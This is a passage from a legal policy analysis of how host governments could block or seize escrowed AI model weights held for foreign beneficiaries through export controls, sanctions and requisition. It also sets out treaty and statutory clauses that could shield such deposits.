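Legion's main argument was that the department may control exports and that using a model over the internet is not an export. Most of the legal commentary leans the same way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* starts from the regulations, under which a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release if it reveals nothing of the technology.

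BIS had also told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software or computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that this held as long as the foreign user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

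The government has two replies. One concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, as Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, giving access to the model begins to look like giving away the technology. But in a similar case, the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code that programmers wrote.

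Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack tool, might qualify as technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. That could justify controlling those answers, but to justify cutting off every foreigner from every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models as the controlled items and did not mention their answers.

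The critics have the better argument about ordinary users, but it does little for a beneficiary entitled to a copy of the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and the *Harvard Law Review* agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. An exception for published software might cover a model that anyone can download, but it would not cover weights that a developer puts in escrow to keep them secret. A beneficiary entitled only to use the model on the custodian's computers would have a stronger case than one entitled to the file.

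### An order that claimed no property

If Congress had passed a law in May 2026 making the weights of Fable and Mythos immune from attachment and execution, it would not have changed the effect of the June order. Such immunity restrains courts, and the June order involved no claimant, judgment or court. The government did not assert any right to the weights. Anthropic still had title to them, stored them on its own servers and could have continued running them for Americans. It lost only its permission to provide the models to foreigners.

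Russia's central bank was in the same position in 2022, but the June order reached further in one respect. OFAC's directive named the Russian institutions it targeted, while Lutnick named only Anthropic and its models. Foreign users everywhere lost access without any finding about them, so a beneficiary with a perfect record would have had no finding to rebut.

### Export licensing of an escrowed copy

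Suppose an American developer deposits a copy of its model weights with a custodian in Virginia. If the developer stops serving a particular foreign country, the custodian must release the copy to that country's government or run the model for it.

A letter like Lutnick's, if sent only to the developer, would make the developer stop serving the country, which is the condition for releasing the weights. An "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it, so the custodian might be free to hand over the weights until it received its own letter. Officials who knew about the escrow would soon close that gap, since they can send another letter without a hearing or rulemaking.

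Once the letter came, the custodian would have to keep the copy, apply for a licence and wait. It could not avoid the licence requirement by giving the weights to the beneficiary's diplomats in Washington, because they are foreign persons too. The beneficiary would depend on the custodian to apply. If the custodian had to choose between incurring penalties and breaching its contract, it would probably obey the government.

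The department could also control weights as a class, through a regulation that bound every custodian. It did so once, in January 2025, when the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list as 4E091. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for weights trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and a presumption that BIS would deny every application. Under that rule, an escrow for a foreign beneficiary would have been close to worthless from the day of the deposit unless an exception applied.

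The rule never had much effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091. The United States therefore now has no control on model weights as a class, and a custodian cannot look up in advance whether it will need a licence.

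There is also no published test for when a model becomes dangerous enough to control. Hoefer sets out two possibilities. The government might ask whether a model gives adversaries something they cannot already get elsewhere, or it might act whenever a model has a sensitive capability, whatever rival models can do. Under the first approach, an escrowed copy becomes easier to release as competitors catch up, though it is also worth less by then. Under the second, the custodian might never get permission to release it.

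The government may not even need to send a letter, because a custodian that had watched how it handled model releases might well treat a phone call from the Commerce Department as an order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and that officials approved a wide release in July. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such cases and declined to publish it.

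### Sanctions on the beneficiary

To act against the beneficiary, the president can use the same emergency powers used to freeze Russia's reserves. OFAC's regulations generally define property to include contracts and contingent interests, so the beneficiary's right to receive the weights would very probably count as property, even though the developer owns the weights. A blocking order against the beneficiary would immediately bind every American custodian. Without any court involvement, a custodian would have to refuse to release the weights, hold its copy and report it. It could not return the copy to the developer without a licence, though this would matter little to the developer, which has other copies.

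A ban on services is simpler if the custodian was going to run the model for the beneficiary instead of handing it over. *Harvard Law Review* points out that OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. Under such a ban, the government does not have to show that access is an export or that the beneficiary has an interest in property. It forbids Americans to provide the service, and the custodian must shut off the beneficiary's account. However, OFAC has no real equivalent of the "is informed" letter. It also needs a national emergency that covers the country or people concerned, so it could not easily have copied the June order, which applied worldwide.

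### Taking the weights for the government

Licences and sanctions keep the weights from the beneficiary. A host government might also want the weights for itself, for example because the escrowed model is better than its own.

The president might use his emergency power to "compel" transfers of foreign property, a power the Supreme Court upheld in *Dames & Moore*. If the beneficiary's contingent right is an interest in the weights, the president could probably order the custodian to move the copy wherever he chooses, though he could not ordinarily take title to it.

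The Defense Production Act of 1950 might give the president another route, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. It allows him to make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them before other work. He might use it to make the custodian run the model for the armed forces. It is much less clear that he could use it to obtain the weights, because the custodian does not own them and is not in the business of selling them. The Act once allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. If the government did take the weights for public use, the Constitution would require it to pay the owner.

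Other host states have plainer powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them.

In each of these cases the government orders the custodian to hand something over or do some work. It does not usually need a judge beforehand, though it might need one if the custodian refused. A government that seizes money deprives the owner of it, but one that copies the weights can leave the original in the vault, so the beneficiary might still get everything it was promised. The developer would lose the most, because somebody else would now have its secret, and developers who feared this might refuse to make the deposit.

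| Power | Who receives the order | What the custodian must do | Is a court needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licensing | The custodian, by letter, or everyone, by regulation | Keep the copy until it has a licence | No |
| Blocking the beneficiary's property | Everyone under US jurisdiction | Refuse release, hold the copy and report it | No |
| Ban on services | Everyone under US jurisdiction | Stop running the model for the beneficiary | No |
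| Compelled transfer or production | Usually the custodian | Move or hand over a copy, or run the model for the government | Usually not |

### Whether weights are informational materials

A beneficiary under sanctions would certainly invoke the Berman Amendment, an exception in section 1702(b)(3) of the emergency powers statute. It bars the president from using the statute to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Its examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and artworks. If model weights count as information or informational materials, OFAC could not use the statute to stop a custodian from sending them abroad.

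The argument that the exception covers model weights is plausible. Weights are a file of numbers, and the statute applies regardless of format. OFAC reads the exception as covering only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and escrowed weights meet that condition. Courts have also applied the exception to indirect regulation. In 2020, federal judges in *TikTok v. Trump* and *Marland v. Trump* relied on it to halt restrictions on the video app TikTok, although the government said it was regulating business dealings, not videos.

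On the other side, everything on the statutory list is something people read, watch or listen to. People use weights to make a computer do work, so weights are more like software. Under OFAC's Iran regulations, for example, the exception does not cover exports of software subject to the Export Administration Regulations. Congress also left out of the exception some exports that the government already controlled on national security grounds. Legion raised the exception in its complaint, but no court appears to have decided whether it covers an AI model.

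Even a clear victory on this point might not get the weights released. The exception limits the emergency powers statute, but as *Harvard Law Review* notes, the export control regulations have no such limit. The Commerce Department could still demand a licence for a file that OFAC had no power to stop. The government's authority over a copy of the weights is therefore strong under export controls and doubtful under sanctions. For remote access it is closer to the reverse, because a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, which makes them hard to describe as existing material and easy to describe as a service. Since the government can choose between the two regimes, it does not need either one to cover everything.

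### Copies held abroad

American police could not reach a custodian in Geneva, but the United States would still claim that its export law applied. The Export Administration Regulations cover items of US origin wherever they are, which is why Lutnick's letter could mention re-exports and in-country transfers. If the Geneva custodian held an American model and received a similar letter, the United States would claim that the custodian needed a licence to send the weights to Brazil, or even to give them to the Brazilian embassy in Switzerland.

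Swiss courts would not be obliged to enforce that claim. The custodian might obey anyway, since the United States could cut it off from American goods and software or prosecute its managers if they came within reach. The custodian would also be subject to its own government's powers. Article 4 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, for instance, requires an export licence for an unlisted item once a national authority has told the exporter that the item may be intended for certain weapons or military uses. Lutnick used much the same mechanism.

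The American government has a better chance of stopping the deposit before the weights leave the country. Sending them to Geneva is an export, which the department can block with a letter to the developer. No class control is in force, so a developer could probably make the deposit today without a licence if it had received no letter and the recipient was not under sanctions, but that could change within a month. Once the copy is abroad, the government can only threaten the people who hold it, and no order can recover it after the beneficiary has it.

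American jurisdiction is less certain if somebody abroad changes the weights. A beneficiary might train the model further in its own language, or use it to help build another model. For foreign-made items, jurisdiction under the regulations depends partly on how much of the value comes from controlled American content. It is not obvious how to calculate that share when training has slightly changed all of a model's billions of weights.

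The repealed 2025 rule had reached foreign weights more directly. According to King & Spalding, it covered weights produced abroad with advanced chips if those chips were made with American technology or equipment. A developer in Paris that had never used an American model could have needed US permission to export its own. This reach over foreign weights ended with the rest of the class control in November 2026.

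The same November rule tightened the controls on chips, which may matter as much to a beneficiary, because weights are useless without computers to run them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, counts for a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. A custodian running a frontier model for a large country would probably need more. BIS put conditions on the chips rather than declaring remote access to be an export, and this gives the rule a more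 secure legal basis than the one Lutnick used in June.

The conditions still apply after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in another country later begins serving such customers, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies with American headquarters or parents that meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian ministry could therefore receive its escrowed weights intact from Geneva and still need the Commerce Department's permission to import the chips to run them.

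## What a legal shield for escrowed weights would have to say

A country that stops training frontier models in return for access to somebody else's would want that access to survive an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Several researchers have proposed ways to guarantee access, but they have written much less about how to restrain the government of the country where the model runs.

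### Published proposals for guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, advise countries without a frontier developer to negotiate standing assurances, as they do for energy and defence supplies. Under these assurances, the government that controls the models would publish its criteria for restricting them, consult its partners first, make exceptions for allies and provide remedies. Woodward and Rogoyski also want export deals to include "enforceable continuity guarantees", but the phrase doesn't specify who would enforce them against the government that gave them.

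Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes trading access to AI for binding obligations on extreme risks. He bases this on Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised to share peaceful nuclear technology, though he warns that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers never fully kept that promise. He would provide access mainly through open models and shared regional computing centres. A government cannot easily take back an open model once people have downloaded it, but a country that needs a closed model would not have that protection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage countries to join a ban on the largest training runs.

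Countries could also build models together. Uppsala University (2026) describes a partnership that would guarantee its members access to its models and influence over their training. The partnership's computers would still be in some country's territory. In Forethought's plan, half of them would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in case the American government tried to take over. But releasing weights would require two thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52 percent, so it could lawfully block any release. The draft treaty has no clause giving the project immunity from the governments that host its computers.

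Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state supplying access to a model over the internet keeps "full physical and legal control" of the data centres. They explain how the state could prove that it was supplying the right model. They consider whether it would keep doing so to be mainly a question of political commitment and outside the scope of their work.

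No published proposal appears to set out a legal immunity for escrowed weights against the host government. The terms below are therefore inferences from the precedents for money and nuclear fuel, and from one digital precedent. The digital precedent is the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* (2017), under which Estonia arranged to keep government data in a Luxembourg data centre, often called a data embassy.

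In a variant of the earlier example, the American developer deposits its weights with a custodian in Virginia for a foreign government that has promised not to train frontier models. The United States and that government make a treaty to protect the deposit.

### Immunity from courts

The first clause would protect the escrowed copy from the developer's creditors. Central bank immunity would not help, because the weights belong to a private company. The United States would have to create a new immunity that applied to the copy regardless of who owned it.

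The developer may be more likely to go bankrupt than to face a single creditor with a judgment. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier developers commercially fragile because these companies borrow far more than they earn, but expect that another company would probably buy one that failed. The buyer might pay more for the weights if it could cancel the escrow, and might ask the bankruptcy court for permission to do so. A rival could also seek an injunction against release, claiming that the developer had stolen its trade secrets. A ban on "attachment and execution" would not clearly cover either request. The UN convention's broader phrase, "every form of legal process", would be a better model.

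Immunity for escrowed weights should be easier to justify than immunity for central bank reserves. The port builder gets nothing from an account it cannot seize, but the developer's creditors could still seize and sell the developer's own copy of the weights. They might get a lower price, because a foreign government could later receive the same model.

A lender might require the developer to waive the immunity as a condition of a loan, so the clause should let only the beneficiary waive it. Congress could also pass a law overriding the immunity for one group of creditors, as it did in 2012 for those pursuing the Iranian central bank's bonds.

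### Immunity from the government

The second clause deals with sanctions and requisition. It could start from the UN convention's ban on "any other form of interference" by any branch of government, but it should also list particular measures, because a government might deny that freezing or copying the weights was interference. The list should include:

- blocking orders, and bans on transactions or services
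- requisition, compelled transfer, and orders to run the model for the government
- orders to copy, alter or delete the weights
- export controls on releasing the weights or providing access to the model

The clause should also state that the list is not exhaustive. Otherwise, a future government could use a power that the drafters did not think to include.

The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg is a good source for the wording. The two governments considered the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations insufficient for hosting data, so they spelled out the protections in the agreement. No Luxembourg official may enter the premises without Estonia's approval, though approval is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's data are inviolable, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict communications from the premises. The rule on communications would be especially useful for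 weights, since the custodian might deliver them over a network.

The custodian also depends on other companies for electricity, network connections and repairs. If the immunity covered only the custodian, the government could order those companies to stop serving it, much as American sanctions reached the International Criminal Court's staff through their suppliers. The clause should therefore cover any service the custodian needs to carry out a release. The clause still could not bind a third country or physically stop the host. Harack and colleagues point out that even when a foreign party controls a site, the host can restrict which equipment and people enter, and can seize the site by force.

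### The beneficiary's own right

Estonia put its own data in Luxembourg, so protecting the owner was enough. In an escrow, the beneficiary may own nothing until the custodian releases the weights. If the treaty protected only the custodian, the custodian could keep the copy safe and refuse to hand it over. The Bank for International Settlements had strong immunities in 2022 and still suspended Russia's central bank.

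The third clause should therefore give the beneficiary a right to the weights enforceable against both the custodian and the host. It should require the custodian to release the weights when the conditions are met, and prevent the host from blocking the beneficiary's claim as foreign property.

The treaty should also require the weights to be released after any loss of service longer than an agreed number of days, whoever caused it. Otherwise, a developer that cut off the beneficiary on government orders, as Anthropic did to its customers in June 2026, could argue that it had not broken its contract, so the release conditions had not been met.

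The shield must also specify who can act for the beneficiary. The United States decided who could give instructions for Afghan and Venezuelan money, and it could do the same with weights by recognising a rival government. Under the Estonian agreement, if Luxembourg cannot identify Estonia's authorised representative after the agreement ends, it must protect the data and give them only to a legal representative of Estonia. That prevents a hasty transfer but does not settle who decides which representative is genuine. An escrow treaty could give that decision to a body the host does not control. The body should also be able to delay a release if a genuine representative may be acting under threat, as the Czechoslovak bank's directors were in 1939.

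### Export permission before the deposit

The fourth clause addresses the June order most directly. A host might argue that withholding an export licence is not interference, so the treaty should grant permission in advance, much as Kazakhstan and Russia made promises about moving uranium out of the fuel reserves.

For weights, the permission should cover the file, later versions, technical help, and use of the model on the custodian's computers. It should also cover the chips needed to run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 AI accelerators.

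An ordinary licence would be weak protection, because the Commerce Department can generally suspend or revoke one without notice. The permission should be written into both the treaty and a statute, and officials should be able to withdraw it only under the treaty's security exception.

A host government is unlikely to approve the export of a model that does not yet exist, but it could test each version when the developer deposits it, and then either approve its future release or refuse the deposit. A refusal would still hurt the beneficiary, but it would come while the beneficiary could still suspend its own commitments. The host might approve only weak models, so the treaty would need to set a minimum standard, such as a limit on how far approved models may lag behind the best model on public sale.

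The host will also want to know what the beneficiary does with the weights. Harack and colleagues expect fear of misuse to remain the main limit on agreements to transfer AI resources. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* are mechanisms built into AI chips that could check how the chips are used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that many chip users would want to use these guarantees to prove that they were meeting export licence conditions. A beneficiary might fear that the same mechanism would let the host turn its model off. Pakistan had a similar worry when the United States considered sharing technology with it to secure its nuclear arsenal, and Harack and colleagues report that no method available at the time could resolve that worry.

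### A law the custodian can rely on

A treaty may not be enough to protect escrowed weights, because a custodian that receives a government order will ask its lawyers what domestic law requires. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts cannot enforce a treaty as domestic law unless Congress has implemented it or the treaty was meant to take effect without legislation.

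The fifth clause should therefore require the host to enact its promises before the developer makes the deposit. Luxembourg did this fairly quickly for Estonia. The two countries signed their agreement on 20 June 2017, and Luxembourg's parliament voted for the bill approving it on 14 November (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi 7185*, 2023).

The American statute would have to override the laws on sanctions, export control and requisition by name. It should also protect custodians from prosecution and fines for releasing the weights. The EU's 2025 regulation does the opposite, protecting custodians that refuse to pay Russia's central bank.

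Congress could repeal the statute the following year. That might breach the treaty, but an American custodian would have to obey the new law. The clause still helps, because cutting off access would require a vote in Congress rather than just a letter from an official.

The host might also withdraw from the treaty. Either side can end the Estonian agreement on 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then hand Estonia's data and equipment to Estonia's representative. An escrow treaty should similarly let the beneficiary collect the weights during the notice period. Otherwise, the host could escape its obligations by giving notice and waiting for the period to end.

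### Three drafts against four events

The table compares three versions of the shield. The first is a statute that gives the copy immunity from courts. The second adds a treaty in which the host promises immunity from executive measures, including sanctions and requisition, but does not mention export licences. The third adds advance export permission and a law that puts all the promises into effect.

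| Event | Court immunity only | With immunity from executive measures | With export permission and implementing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A creditor attaches the copy | The court must lift the attachment | The court must lift the attachment | The court must lift the attachment |
| The host puts sanctions on the beneficiary | The custodian must refuse release | The host breaks the treaty, but the custodian probably still refuses | The custodian can lawfully release the weights |
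| The host refuses an export licence | The custodian cannot release the weights abroad | The host can deny that this is interference, and the weights stay where they are | The custodian needs no new licence |
| The host orders the custodian to surrender the weights | The custodian probably has to obey | The host breaks the treaty, but the custodian probably obeys | The custodian can refuse and go to court, but the host can use force |

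Under the second draft, the beneficiary has a good complaint against the United States in at most three of the four cases and gets the weights in only one. The third draft does much better, provided that Congress does not change the law and the treaty has no exception broad enough to undo it.

### How much room to leave for security

The United States would have good reason to reject a treaty with no security exception. Researchers might discover, a year after the deposit, that the model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. If the beneficiary already had the weights by then, the government could not get them back.

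Legal conditions on the use of released weights would offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for military purposes although the licence forbade it. A beneficiary with good intentions might also have poor security. Thieves could steal the weights, strip out the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version, a danger described in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Other countries would face the same danger, so they, like the host, would have an interest in stopping the release. Developers might also refuse to deposit their best models if nobody could ever intervene.

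A broad exception, however, can make the rest of the treaty nearly worthless. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 but, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, had not enacted it. The draft would let a foreign government apply its own law to a data centre in the kingdom. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* compares the data centre's privileges, which include inviolable data, to those of a diplomatic mission. But the Council of Ministers could end any agreement covering such a data centre to protect "the Kingdom's safety, national security, and sovereignty", as Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* lists "diplomatic issues" as another ground. A guest country could therefore lose its protection during a dispute with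 Saudi Arabia, which is when it would need it.

The history of satellite navigation suggests that countries build their own alternatives when they cannot trust an assurance. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the risk of denial was enough to make Europe and China build their own systems and Russia revive its old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. A country that expected to lose access to escrowed weights in a crisis would likewise have a reason to train its own frontier model, which the bargain was supposed to prevent.

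A narrow exception seems the best compromise. The host could invoke it only over a dangerous capability that tests had found in the model, not over a trade dispute or the beneficiary's foreign policy. The exception would not apply if the beneficiary could already get the same capability elsewhere. The host could postpone the release for 30 days, and an independent panel would have to approve any extension. During the delay, the custodian could run the model for the beneficiary behind filters or release an older version. *Beyond the Binary* similarly recommends letting researchers work with a high-risk model without receiving its weights.

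The host might not want to show a panel how to misuse the model. Harack and colleagues describe a possible solution, designed for checking compliance with AI agreements. Assessors would examine secret material inside a data centre that both sides had inspected, and send out only a single yes or no for each question. A panel could use the same method to confirm a dangerous capability without publishing it. But Harack and colleagues acknowledge that such a site faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

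These limits would not have prevented the June order, because the Commerce Department lifted it in less than 30 days. The department would have needed the panel's approval to keep it longer.

### A remedy that arrives in time

The dispute procedure in the Estonian agreement would be too slow for an escrow. Each government has two months to appoint an arbitrator. If the three-member tribunal is still incomplete after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments. The agreement sets no deadline for a ruling and does not mention interim orders. Controls as short as those in June could be imposed and lifted before the tribunal had any members.

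Compensation would also help less when a country loses access to model weights than when it loses access to money. A central bank that recovers its $10 billion with interest has most of what it lost, but a country that used a model to defend its power grid cannot retroactively protect the grid for the months it had no model.

The last clause should therefore set up, in advance, a panel that can give the custodian binding orders within days. Releasing the weights would be irreversible, so the panel's interim order should normally require the custodian to keep the model running for the beneficiary. The panel could order the release of the weights after a full hearing.

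The treaty could also make release the default, so that delay would work against the host. Patell and Guest describe the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint of serious non-performance set a deadline. UN sanctions then returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. In an escrow, the beneficiary's notice could start a 30-day period, after which the custodian would have to release the weights unless the panel had upheld an objection.

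All this assumes the custodian can act. If federal agents have taken its servers, a ruling against the United States will not bring the model back. A second custodian in another country would help, but each extra copy gives thieves another target.

Encryption can spread control without spreading usable copies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which weights stay unusable until an oversight body supplies a key. The beneficiary could hold the locked file from the start, while five countries each held a share of the key. If unlocking the file required all five shares, every country would have a veto. Destroying one share would also end access for good, as Harack and colleagues point out for a similar scheme. If any three shares were enough, the beneficiary could still open the file when the United States withheld its share. To stop a dangerous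 release, the United States would have to persuade two of the other four countries to refuse as well.

That is probably stronger protection than any promise by a single host, but that strength is also why the United States might never agree to it. The United States would have to let the locked file leave the country and permit the other governments to use their shares. Those governments might also give in to American pressure.

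The beneficiary would still depend on the developer for new versions, and the United States could stop their delivery with one letter. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after 24 months without an update, a country could train a model as good as the one in escrow with an eighth of the computing power originally needed.
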